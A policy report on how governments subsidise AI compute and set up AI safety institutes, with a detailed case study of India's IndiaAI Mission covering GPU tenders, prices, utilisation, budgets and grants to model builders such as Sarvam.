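# National programmes for subsidised AI compute and AI safety institutes: how they are designed and what they can enforce

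## How states subsidise compute, what safety institutes do, and what makes a rule binding

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. A small group of private companies, mainly American and Chinese, controls most AI compute. Governments have bought supercomputers for weather forecasting and weapons research for decades. In the 2020s, many began to spend public money on GPUs for AI so that universities, startups and public bodies could build models too. Several also published guidelines or passed laws on AI and founded AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities. India, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, South Korea and Japan each have some version of all three policies.

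Compute subsidies, safety institutes and AI rules can operate separately. A startup can receive subsidised GPUs without having to submit its model for testing, and an institute can discover a danger that no authority has to act on. Whether they connect depends on the terms of the subsidy, the powers of the institute and how binding the rules are.

### Why governments pay for compute

The most obvious reason states subsidise compute is its price. Martens's policy brief for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?*, put the cost of one Nvidia AI chip at more than $30,000. At $30,000 each, the 600,000 chips in Meta's largest computing centre would cost $18 billion, over twice what the EU had budgeted for its supercomputing programme from 2021 to 2027. No university can buy on that scale. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of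 Compute* (2023) concluded that because such investments are risky and expensive, "the market alone will be unable to meet demand".

High prices also concentrate the work in a few firms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites the gap in compute as one reason many computer science professors have moved to industry, which leaves fewer people to train the next generation and to check what companies claim about their own models. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, argue that scientific knowledge is a public good, because nobody can keep others from benefiting from it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Its producers therefore earn little from it directly and cannot pay for GPUs out of the proceeds.

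Governments also worry about dependence on foreign suppliers. The Council of the EU justified public support for very large AI data centres by "long-term competitiveness and strategic autonomy". This argument deserves more suspicion than the others, partly because Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes Nvidia, which sells the chips, as a primary driver and beneficiary of the idea that every country needs its own AI. A state that stops renting from an American cloud and buys American GPUs still depends on American suppliers, now for chips. Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* sensibly proposes that sovereignty spending is justified if it changes what a government can demand from suppliers or other states. Spending on capacity that many others also have does not meet this test.

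The standard objection to subsidised compute is that the market would supply it anyway. Martens makes this objection most forcefully for derived models, the specialised systems that developers build on top of a large existing one. More than a dozen appeared every hour when he wrote, and he saw no market failure there for taxpayers to correct. He adds that compute itself is not a public good, because two users cannot run jobs on the same chip at the same moment and the owner can easily exclude people. If the state sells time on its machines below the market price, it competes unfairly with private providers.

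Nagar and Eaves's claim is compatible with all of this, since it concerns what researchers produce with compute. The disagreement is over who should receive it. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends aiming public compute at research that industry is likely to neglect, such as models for neglected tropical diseases or for languages with little digital text. A subsidy for that work is justified despite the objection, but a subsidy for a startup that adapts a commercial chatbot is much harder to justify. National programmes often serve both kinds of user.

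A compute subsidy may cost more than consumers gain from it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models a state that pays a fixed proportion of firms' compute bills. In the model, consumers always benefit, and their gain can exceed the public spending when compute and data preparation are relatively cheap. When these are expensive, each further improvement in a product costs so much that the subsidy achieves little. High prices prompted governments to step in, so this result weakens the argument for subsidies based on price. However, the model measures benefits to consumers and offers little evidence about the value of public research.

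### The instruments, and who carries the risk

Programmes usually price and ration compute in GPU-hours (one GPU used for one hour). The main ways of paying for compute differ in who owns the chips and who loses money if demand is low.

| Instrument | How it works | Who owns the chips | Who bears the risk of weak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned machine | The state buys a supercomputer and gives out time on it, often free | The state or a public laboratory | The state |
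| Price subsidy on private clouds | Cloud companies offer GPU-hours at an agreed price and the state pays part of it | The cloud companies | The cloud companies, unless the state promises a minimum of use |
| Reimbursement or voucher | Users rent on the market and claim back part of the bill, or pay with state credit | The cloud companies | The cloud companies |
| Donated capacity | Companies give cloud credits or machine time to a public programme | The donors | The donors, who can usually sell unused time elsewhere |
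| Competitive grant of GPUs | The state buys or leases GPUs and lends blocks of them to the winners of a contest | The state, or a cloud company under a lease | The state |
| Guaranteed purchase | Private investors build a data centre and the state promises in advance to buy some of its compute | The investors | The state for the share it promised to buy, the investors for the rest |

A state that owns its computing hardware controls it, but also bears the cost if it buys the wrong kind. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with more than twenty policymakers and experts. It found that officials relied on judgement when buying AI hardware because they had no reliable forecasts of demand. Some in the UK now consider the national supercomputer ARCHER2 a bad investment because it runs entirely on general-purpose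 processors, which are poorly suited to AI research.

A state that pays for private cloud time instead spends money only on hours that somebody uses, and can switch to newer chips when they arrive. Davies and Vipra count the state's lower financial exposure as an advantage, but warn that it has less control over the infrastructure and may be subsidising companies that already dominate the market. FedScoop reported that the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two American research groups, criticised the planned US research resource as "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech".

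Whether a compute subsidy comes as a discount or a refund matters to small firms. Suppose a startup needs $100,000 of compute and the state covers half. The startup must find $50,000 if the subsidy is a discount, but the full $100,000 if it has to wait for a refund, which may rule out the firms the scheme is meant to help. Shenzhen, China, spends 500 million yuan a year on covering up to half of compute costs, and how much this helps a young company depends a good deal on when the money arrives.

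The newest of these arrangements is guaranteed purchase, which the EU has chosen for its planned "AI gigafactories". According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), it appeals to investors because they pay for construction up front knowing that part of their future income is secure. They still have to find customers for any capacity the state has not promised to buy. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* argues that the plan focuses on Europe's past shortage of supply and overlooks demand. A researcher at the think tank CEPS told Science Business, "I don't think demand will necessarily come if you build these."

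A state can attach conditions to whichever instrument it picks. Davies and Vipra found that the most common conditions were publishing results openly and using particular licences, and that few programmes required a share of profits. They suggest that safety testing could also become a condition.

### Four ways to count the same GPUs

Official figures for these programmes are hard to compare because they describe capacity at different stages, from announced to installed, allocated and used. In a hypothetical country, the government announces 10,000 GPUs. Two years later, 6,000 are installed and working in data centres, a committee has allocated 4,000 of those to named projects, and the projects use 2,500 on an average day. All four figures are accurate, but over a year the used GPUs deliver 21.9 million GPU-hours, a quarter of the 87.6 million that the announcement implied.

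The gaps between announced, installed, allocated and used GPUs have different causes. Announced GPUs may not be installed because of problems with budgets, tenders, chip deliveries or electricity supply. Installed GPUs go unallocated when the eligibility rules are narrow, the committee is slow or the chips are of the wrong kind. Allocated GPUs go unused when recipients lack data or cannot operate a large cluster. Davies and Vipra's interviewees reported a particular shortage of people skilled in networking and in the software that runs the chips, which buying more hardware does not fix. Low use can therefore mean either that nobody wanted the compute or that the people who wanted it never got it to work, and the only way to tell which is to examine the stages between announcement and use.

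### What a safety institute does

The UK created the first AI safety institute. In April 2023 its government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the general-purpose models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. That September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce, "frontier" models being those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. It became the AI Safety Institute in November, around the AI safety summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park. Until then, companies had only briefed officials about the risks of frontier models. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) recounts that the companies at the summit committed to independent testing. The United States also announced its own institute in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024.

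*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three institutes together as small technical bodies inside government, with a mandate for advanced AI but no regulatory powers. Their main work is evaluating models. The British institute checked whether a model could help with cyberattacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry or biology, or act on its own in ways people would struggle to control. It also checked how easily users could get around the model's safeguards. When an institute does this before a model's release, with the developer's cooperation, it is called pre-deployment testing.

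Safety institutes also have other functions that follow from their tests. They research how to measure risk, since the methods are still new, and help write standards so that two laboratories testing the same model can compare results. They also advise ministers and share findings with each other. The balance of this work varies between institutes. In 2024 the UK was publishing substantial evaluations of its own, while Japan planned to draw on tests that others had developed.

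The model spread fast. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to form an international network of institutes. The network now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but are not members, although Germany decided in June 2026 to found an institute. The network completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The British and American institutes and the network itself have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and the network is now called the International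 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The first-wave institutes carried out these functions without the four powers that would matter most to a developer: to demand access to a model, order changes to it, impose a fine and stop a release. The EU's AI Office is the exception, because it does the work of a safety institute and also enforces the EU's AI Act.

Araujo and colleagues make a reasonable case for leaving out legal powers. They argue that not having them kept the institutes small, expert and out of political fights, and that companies had reason to cooperate anyway because refusing might lead to stricter law. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, warns that an institute that depends on goodwill risks losing access if it criticises a company too harshly, and that the company can advertise that a government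 tested its model without disclosing what the testers found. Events in autumn 2026 support him, though the pressure came from the White House rather than a company. It asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). A legal right to access would at least have given the institute grounds to object.

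A ministry or regulator could hold the powers instead of the institute and act on the institute's findings, provided there is a formal process for doing so. Wählisch advises Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand corrective action once researchers find a serious threat.

### How binding is a rule?

Governments use words such as "framework", "commitment" and "requirement" for measures that range from stated aims to enforceable laws, with several degrees in between. For a developer, a rule is binding if a law or contract imposes a duty and a named body can enforce that duty with a sanction.

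| Step | Who is bound | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published principle | Nobody | Nobody officially | Criticism at most |
| Voluntary agreement | The companies that signed | The other party, as far as the company allows | Embarrassment, or the end of the agreement |
| Contract condition | Whoever took the money or the compute | The funder | Whatever the contract provides: loss of access, repayment, a lawsuit |
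| Statute without penalty | Everyone the statute covers | A ministry or agency, often by asking for information | Advice or public naming |
| Statute with a penalty not yet applied | Everyone the statute covers | An agency that cannot yet impose the penalty, or has not done so | Nothing for now, possibly a fine later |
| Statute with an active enforcer | Everyone the statute covers | An agency that investigates and opens cases | Orders, fines or a ban |

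The Bletchley Declaration, in which governments agreed that AI should be safe and trustworthy, belongs in the top row. The testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the American institute in 2024 belong in the second row. One example of a contract condition is that companies can use the EU's supercomputers free of charge if they commit to publishing their results.

This order only roughly reflects strength. A contract that lets the funder cut off a user's GPUs immediately may change behaviour more than a statute with no penalty. But the contract binds only those who accept the subsidy, and a company rich enough to train a frontier model has little need to apply. Statutes apply more widely, but often not to everyone. Some impose their heaviest duties only above a compute threshold, a set amount of training compute measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations).

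A voluntary document can also gain force from a binding one that refers to it. Signing the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to use more burdensome means to prove that it complies with the Act. Indian or Japanese guidelines could similarly gain force if a funding contract or a later law referred to them.

An active enforcer may not need to use its formal powers. Meta held back its most advanced AI models from the EU at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, which enforces a privacy law with heavy fines. Martens cites this as a drawback of European regulation, and it was one for users who wanted the models. A safety institute without formal powers can make the same request, but a company that refuses doesn't risk a fine.

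## India: renting private GPUs to startups and researchers at a subsidised price

India's main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, pays part of the rent on GPUs that private cloud companies own. The Union Cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so at ₹90 to the dollar this is about $1.15 billion. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the Mission through a division called IndiaAI. MeitY broke down the budget in *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), a reply to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament. Compute gets ₹4,563.36 crore, or 44% of the total. Indian foundation models get ₹1,971.37 crore, startup financing ₹1,942.5 crore, datasets ₹199.55 crore and safety work ₹20.46 crore. The rest goes to applications, training courses and overheads.

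In research by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, technology and policy experts warned against a strategy centred on acquiring chips. They wanted public money to support data centres, cloud adoption and Indian software as well. The research also found that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were already meeting current demand, which in hindsight was the more important point.

### From tender to user

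On 16 August 2024, IndiaAI invited cloud companies to apply for a place on an approved list, a process Indian officials call empanelment. A place lasts 36 months, and IndiaAI can extend it by 12, according to the government's e-governance division (NeGD, 2025). Nineteen companies applied and offered 18,693 GPUs in total, nearly twice the IndiaAI Mission's target of 10,000.

Each bidder quoted an hourly price for every type of chip it wanted to supply, with separate quotes for longer rentals. The lowest quote in a category is the L1 price, and other bidders must match it to supply that chip. The government told parliament on 21 March 2025 that 14,517 GPUs were on offer at L1 prices (Rajya Sabha, 2025). The other 4,176 probably belonged to bidders who had not accepted the L1 price by then.

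Users apply through an online portal, which also assigns their supplier. Communications Today's *The IndiaAI GPU procurement makes progress* reports that every request for a given chip goes first to the company that bid lowest, then to the next-lowest bidders in turn as capacity runs out. A company that only matched the lowest (L1) price therefore earns nothing from the scheme until the lowest bidder is full. This matters mainly when demand is weak, because the companies at the back of the queue are left with expensive chips and no customers for them.

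IndiaAI sent the first ten winners letters of intent on 7 February 2025 and gave them six months to make their GPUs available. Only companies that had bought the chips and connected their systems to the portal could receive work. Three companies, Yotta, E2E Networks and NxtGen, had done so by late April. A second round of bidding brought in more suppliers, and on 30 May the government announced a total of 34,333 GPUs.

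Installation was much slower. Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* reported that about 17,300 GPUs, half the announced total, had been installed before the 7 August 2025 deadline. Jio Platforms, part of the Reliance group, and CtrlS Datacenters had installed none. Jio was still buying its 1,020 GPUs and expected to connect them to the portal by the third quarter of the year, so it could easily miss the deadline. Yotta had installed nearly half of its allotment and NxtGen 51%. E2E told Inc42 that all of its committed GPUs were available (*Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*).

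A weakness of the tender is that a company can set the price for all its competitors before it has shown that it can deliver at that price. In the second round, Cyfuture bid lowest in every category it entered, including single H100s, the Nvidia chips that many developers use to train large models. At the time of that count, weeks before the August deadline, it had installed 4% of its allotment. Cyfuture had only recently been selected, so the figure is weak evidence about the company itself.

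The programme is open to startups, small businesses, universities, researchers, government bodies, public sector agencies and anyone else IndiaAI approves. Singh (2026) reports in *India's AI compute race* that larger requests go through an extra review. For an ordinary approved project, the state pays up to 40% of the compute bill and the user pays the rest. India also plans some hardware of its own, including a secure cluster of 3,000 GPUs for strategic uses, but private chips make up most of the programme.

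### What a GPU-hour costs

Ministers usually advertise a price of about ₹65 per GPU-hour. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that this was the average across 34,381 GPUs, according to siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*. That is close to the ₹69 a user would pay at 60% of the average L1 (lowest-bid) price of ₹115.

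The average includes many chips too weak to train a large model. Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) lists the winning bids from the second round. The last column below applies the 40% subsidy to those bids.

| Chip | L1 price on demand, per hour | L1 price on a one-month rental, per hour | What the user pays after a 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
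| Nvidia L4 | ₹45 | ₹29 | ₹17–27 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | ₹58 | ₹47 | ₹28–35 |
| Nvidia L40S | ₹68 | ₹50 | ₹30–41 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | ₹136 | ₹89 | ₹53–82 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | ₹153 | ₹134 | ₹80–92 |
| Nvidia B200 SXM | ₹323 | ₹308 | ₹185–194 |

A startup that wants H100s pays 25–40% more than the advertised price, and one that wants the newer B200s pays almost three times as much. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026) describes access as costing "under ₹100 per hour", which is true of the H100 but not the B200. The winning bids also contain oddities worth checking. For example, four H200s cost ₹1,360 an hour on demand and eight cost ₹1,125, so a user who needs four would save money by renting eight.

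These prices are still low. Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* reports that Vaishnaw compared the Indian average with a world rate of $2.50 to $3, or about ₹259, an hour. The Indian average includes cheaper chips, which makes India look better, so the H100's on-demand price of ₹153 is a fairer comparison. Against ₹259, a subsidised H100 user saves about ₹167 an hour, of which ₹106 comes from the bidding and only ₹61 from the state. Most of the discount therefore comes out of what providers could otherwise charge, and it is worthwhile for them only if their chips are busy.

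### How much of the capacity anyone uses

In March 2026 Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the Lok Sabha that the Mission had onboarded 38,231 GPUs and approved 190 projects (IANS, *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem*, 2026). "Onboarded" is the official term for a GPU that a provider has committed to the programme, even if it is idle or still on order.

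The most detailed figures on use come from a letter IndiaAI sent to the providers, which The Economic Times reported. Providers had committed 33,099 GPUs. IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them (38%) to users, who were running 7,418 (22% of those committed). The website veda.ng, which reviewed the Mission's accounts in August 2026, repeated the figures without giving the letter's date. As far as veda.ng could establish, the ministry has not confirmed them to parliament. The committed total is 5,132 below the number Prasada gave.

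If the letter is accurate, IndiaAI had not assigned 20,461 of the committed GPUs to anyone, and another 5,220 were assigned to users who were not running them. The main problem would then be a shortage of applicants or approvals, with technical difficulties a smaller one.

There is some evidence for each explanation. IndiaAI received 506 proposals for foundation models by the end of April 2025 and had selected 20 by August 2026, so demand for help was not tiny. It is unknown how many of the rest deserved GPUs. According to veda.ng, researchers warned in 2025 that friction in the eligibility rules would leave compute idle. One consultant told Singh that a seven-day cap on leases "creates real operational risk" for companies adapting a model, because the lease can end before the job is finished. He added that startups want predictable access more than cheaper chips. They often promise their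 customers a fixed price for a long period and can't absorb a sudden rise in compute costs.

Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, gave Singh another reason. He said a large share of the GPUs are better suited to inference (running a finished model) than to training a frontier one. This seems inconsistent with what providers promised in the tender, since H100s and H200s, both capable training chips, made up 77% of the first round. His complaint about reliability is more persuasive. AIRAWAT, an older state-owned AI supercomputer, has had periods of downtime, and a researcher cannot plan a long training run without some guarantee of uptime.

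By August 2026 the number of approved projects had risen to 237. In another reply to the Lok Sabha, Prasada said the government had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours for subsidised projects, according to ANI, in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That total looks very small beside the Mission's capacity, and it is smaller than a single reported grant. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup that builds language models, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, which is about 18 million GPU-hours if used continuously.

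| What the figure covers | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| 38,231 onboarded GPUs running for a year | 335 million |
| 7,418 GPUs in use, running for a year | 65 million |
| Sarvam's 4,096 H100s, running for six months | 17.9 million |
| Official total sanctioned by August 2026 | 9.3 million |

The official total must count something narrower than all the compute the Mission supports, because Sarvam's grant alone is almost twice as large. The grant figure is credible because the reported bill for Sarvam's GPUs, ₹246.71 crore for 17.9 million GPU-hours, works out to about ₹138 an hour, which is right for an H100 at tender prices. The official total is 2.8% of what the onboarded GPUs could deliver in a year, and the 7,418 GPUs in use would get through it in 52 days.

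The August total may exclude companies building foundation models, such as Sarvam, because the Mission supports them through a separate pillar, but that would not close the gap. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, cites an analysis by the Indian news site ThePrint of 304 approvals on the compute portal up to 8 October 2026. The analysis found that the government had committed ₹1,275 crore in subsidies, of which about ₹217 crore was for users other than the model builders. If the state pays 40% of an average price of ₹115 per GPU-hour, ₹217 crore covers 47 million GPU-hours, five times the August total. Approvals made after August may explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. The ministry may be counting an hour on an eight-GPU server as one hour, or counting only the hours it sanctioned in a particular period.

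IndiaAI could settle the matter by publishing a fuller list of approvals, with the type and number of GPUs, the rental dates, and the hours sanctioned and consumed for each, and by stating whether its total includes the foundation-model builders. It should already hold most of this information, because it needs it to calculate its share of each bill.

### Outlay, budgets and cash

The Mission's funding also shrinks at each stage between announcement and use. The ₹10,371.92 crore outlay is a five-year ceiling, and the government decides each year how much of it to release.

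The IndiaAI Mission spent ₹19.24 crore in 2024-25, its first full financial year, according to the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre. The government then budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025-26, which CeRAI's *Announcements on AI in the 2025-26 Union Budget* calculated as a rise of 1,056% over the previous year's revised estimate, but later cut this to ₹800 crore. It allotted ₹1,000 crore for 2026-27, as ThePrint reported in *Budget 2026 allocates Rs 1,000 crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Even if the Mission spends all of the two latest allotments, it will have used about 18% of its outlay after three financial years.

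The cash has arrived even more slowly. IndiaAI had received a total of ₹400.94 crore, or 3.9% of the outlay, by 9 February 2026, according to a 13 February reply to the Rajya Sabha that veda.ng cites. If about ₹19 crore of that was for the first year, IndiaAI had received less than half of its reduced 2025-26 budget with seven weeks of the financial year left.

Takshashila's analysis of the 2026-27 budget puts the subsidy "disbursed" under the compute pillar at over ₹1,100 crore, more than 85% of it for Indian generative models. This figure almost certainly describes commitments, because IndiaAI had received only ₹401 crore for all seven pillars. ThePrint's count of the portal, which explicitly covers committed money, has a similar total and a similar share for model builders.

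An older figure probably has the same fault. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that the Mission had disbursed about ₹111.85 crore in GPU subsidies when only four model builders had approval. Sarvam's ₹98.68 crore would be 88% of that, yet its chips had only begun to arrive in May 2025 and its grant covered six months of use. Anyone comparing India with another country should therefore check whether a "disbursed" subsidy has left the government's account. The replies to parliament give the budget for each pillar and the total cash received, but not the spending on each pillar, so nobody outside the ministry can tell how much has been spent on GPUs.

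### Sarvam and the other model builders

The government selected Sarvam on 26 April 2025 to build an open-source language model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its GPUs came from Yotta, which received 4,096 H100s for the project in early May and expected another 2,592 by July. The first batch was nearly a quarter of all the GPUs the providers had installed by mid-2025.

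Sources disagree on how much of Sarvam's bill the state paid. The IndiaAI website listed a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore towards a cost of ₹246.71 crore, which is the standard 40%, according to TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam's Open Source Leap in AI*. Outlook Business relayed a Moneycontrol report that foundation models receive a 100% subsidy and that the 40% rate applies only to other work. A government fact sheet from the Press Information Bureau matches the higher rate, since it gives Sarvam's "financial and compute support" as ₹246.72 crore, the whole bill. *India AI Stack*, another government document, gives a third rate of up to 25% of compute costs, provided through "a mix of grants and equity".

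The equity may explain the first two versions. Sarvam gave the government compulsorily convertible debentures, a form of debt that turns into shares instead of being repaid. The Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reported that they were expected to convert into 1% to 2% of the company during a funding round that valued it at about $1.5 billion. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. The 40% subsidy comes to about $11 million, which is below that range, but the other 60% of the bill comes to about $16 million, or 1.1% of the company. So the state may have covered the full cost, 40% as a grant and 60% in exchange for shares. This is a guess from the numbers, and the conversion terms could change it, but it fits what Sarvam's leaders told Elets eGov, that the support was an equity-based investment and not a grant.

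If the guess is right, taxpayers would share in Sarvam's success, and the company would not need ₹148 crore in cash to train its first large models, as it would have with a 40% discount. The terms reported for Sarvam concern money and ownership, and none requires safety testing. Other recipients may have different terms.

Sarvam received the first of twelve awards. Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* (2026) lists all twelve, from ₹2.61 crore for GenLoop to ₹1,058.52 crore for BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. They total about ₹2,194 crore, more than the Mission's budget for foundation models, so some of the money presumably comes from the compute pillar. According to IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*, the support covers compute and includes an allowance for other costs such as datasets and staff.

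Several teams had launched models by August 2026. Sarvam launched two, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the larger somewhat short of the 120 billion it had planned. Gnani.AI launched a speech-to-speech model, BharatGen a family of multilingual models and Avataar AI a video generator. The developers keep the intellectual property. These are real results for a programme barely two years old, and large foreign developers have less reason to prioritise Indian-language speech and text. But the launches don't show how good the models are or how many people use them. *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, an October 2026 study of Indian data centres by the American consultancy Rhodium Group, concluded that India's efforts to build frontier models from scratch had "run into walls" and that Chinese models were an attractive starting point.

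That conclusion soon became politically awkward. In November 2026 Sarvam announced a service that lets customers run open-weight models, several of them Chinese. Critics asked why a company with state-subsidised GPUs was building a business on foreign models. Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reported that the government denied Sarvam had misused its support, and that the company said the service ran on GPUs it had bought with private money. Both statements can be true without fully answering the critics, because a subsidy for one part of a company's work frees its own money for another part, even if the two parts use separate machines.

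It is harder to say whether so much of the subsidy should go to so few companies. By ThePrint's count, 16 approvals for foundation-model builders accounted for 83% of the committed money. Government departments and state-owned companies accounted for another 12.5%. Researchers, students and fellows together got 0.8%, and some individual researchers received only ₹18. Academics and students had a much larger share of the approvals, with 36 of the 190 in March 2026, or 19%.

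Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India defended concentrating the GPUs on a few projects, telling Singh that "scale compounds disproportionately in the world of frontier models". He has a point, because a large model needs thousands of GPUs working together, and spreading them over hundreds of projects would produce no large models. Subbarao preferred to give researchers in language technology and safety a basic allocation with little paperwork, and to let startups earn more by showing results. India could do both, because most of the GPUs are unassigned and it could give every credible researcher a useful allocation without taking any from Sarvam.

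### The October 2026 changes

On 12 October 2026 a senior official acknowledged that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government had agreed to let providers sell their capacity to customers anywhere in the world, and was likely to encourage it. The providers had asked for this so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand picked up. They will have to charge foreign customers more than the L1 price.

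Renting idle chips abroad is sensible, but it could create a conflict if domestic demand recovers. A provider that can rent out an H100 abroad for ₹250 has little reason to keep it available for an Indian university at ₹140, so Indian users' access would depend on the priority the contracts give them. Rhodium Group also expects Chinese AI developers, who are short of compute, to want to rent India's spare capacity for as long as American export controls leave gaps around remote access. Its point is about Indian data centres in general, but it would apply equally to GPUs that providers bought for the Mission.

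The second change is much larger. In the latest bidding round, for 10,000 new GPUs, the government will buy five years of GPU time from the winners and pass it on to startups, researchers and others as they apply. The state will therefore bear the cost of idle GPUs, which until now fell on the providers.

The government hasn't said what this will cost, but the older tenders allow a rough estimate. Ten thousand GPUs running for five years deliver 438 million GPU-hours, which would cost about ₹5,040 crore at the average L1 price of ₹115 an hour. That is more than the compute pillar's entire budget. It works out to roughly ₹1,000 crore a year, as much as the whole Mission received for 2026-27. The real price should be lower, because bidders give discounts for long rentals. In the second round, an AMD MI325X cost ₹169 an hour on demand and ₹86 an hour on a twelve-month rental. At half the average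 price, the purchase would still cost about ₹500 crore a year.

Users would pay some of this back, but only for the hours they use. If they pay 60% of the price, the state recovers 60% of its outlay when every hour is used, but 13% when only 22% of hours are used, as the letter to providers suggested for the existing GPUs. The commitment also lasts longer than both the five-year Mission, which ends in 2029, and the four years a first-round company could stay on the approved list. The state gives up the freedom to switch to newer chips.

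The purchase could still be worthwhile. Bidders who are guaranteed payment for their chips can borrow more cheaply and bid lower. A government that has already bought five years of GPU time can also give a team the same GPUs for six months or a year, which would solve the seven-day lease problem and meet Subbarao's request for multi-year commitments. It is not yet clear whether the government will offer longer leases. Without them, or some other measure that brings in users, the guarantee mainly protects the providers' income.

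### Should the money go to data instead?

The physicist Nishant Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that data needs public money more than compute does. Competition makes compute cheaper every year whether or not India subsidises it, he writes, so a subsidy mostly brings access forward by a few years. He says data in Indian languages is getting scarcer because machine-written text is filling the web, privacy law is making collection more expensive, and some languages are losing their last fluent speakers. He would keep the compute subsidy but spend any additional money on recording speech, scanning court records and digitising radio archives.

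The budget supports his case, since it gives compute 23 times as much money as datasets. Subbarao agrees with him, telling Singh that "50,000 H100s will not save you" if little text is available in Indian languages. Market failure is also a stronger reason to subsidise data than chips. Everyone can use a public archive of recordings at once, unlike a chip, so a private company has little reason to pay for one.

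Other parts of Sahdev's argument are weaker. The Mission has mostly rented its GPUs, and the providers have borne the loss in value, yet he writes that it has bought a great many that will be scrap by the middle of the next decade. His objection applies much better to the five-year purchase that the government announced two months after he wrote. He also hopes that data will make Indian models better than foreign ones. If the recordings are public, as he proposes, American and Chinese developers can train on them too. Indians would benefit from better models in their own languages, which is a good reason to fund the work, but Indian companies might gain no lead.

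It is also unclear how much more money the Mission could spend well on data. Its data platform, AIKosh, grew from 367 datasets in May 2025 to 7,541 in February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau, but that count doesn't show how much usable speech or text the datasets contain. The ministry hasn't published how much of the ₹199.55 crore it has spent. If officials have struggled to spend that much, doubling the budget would achieve little until they hire people for the fieldwork and scanning.

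Still, Sahdev is right that additional money would be better spent on data than on GPUs. Another GPU is worth little to India while some 20,000 have no user, and a shortage of good training data may be one reason for that. The five-year purchase is estimated to cost about ₹5,040 crore at average prices, which is 25 times the entire budget for datasets. The government could buy time on 9,000 GPUs instead of 10,000 and use the savings to more than triple its spending on data.

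## India: voluntary guidelines, a safety institute and the move towards a law

While subsidising GPUs, the Indian government chose to address the risks of AI by applying existing laws, asking companies to take further precautions voluntarily and setting up an institute to give technical advice. Within a year, the IT minister was calling for a dedicated AI law, but by early December 2026 his ministry had not published the consultation paper that is supposed to come first.

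### What the guidelines recommend

MeitY, the IT ministry, released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the committee that wrote them. An earlier draft had drawn more than 2,500 public comments.

The committee adapted its seven principles from a Reserve Bank of India report on AI in finance. They are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Under the third, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint", other things being equal. This shows that the committee leans towards innovation, but it settles few real cases, because other things are seldom equal when a product could hurt someone.

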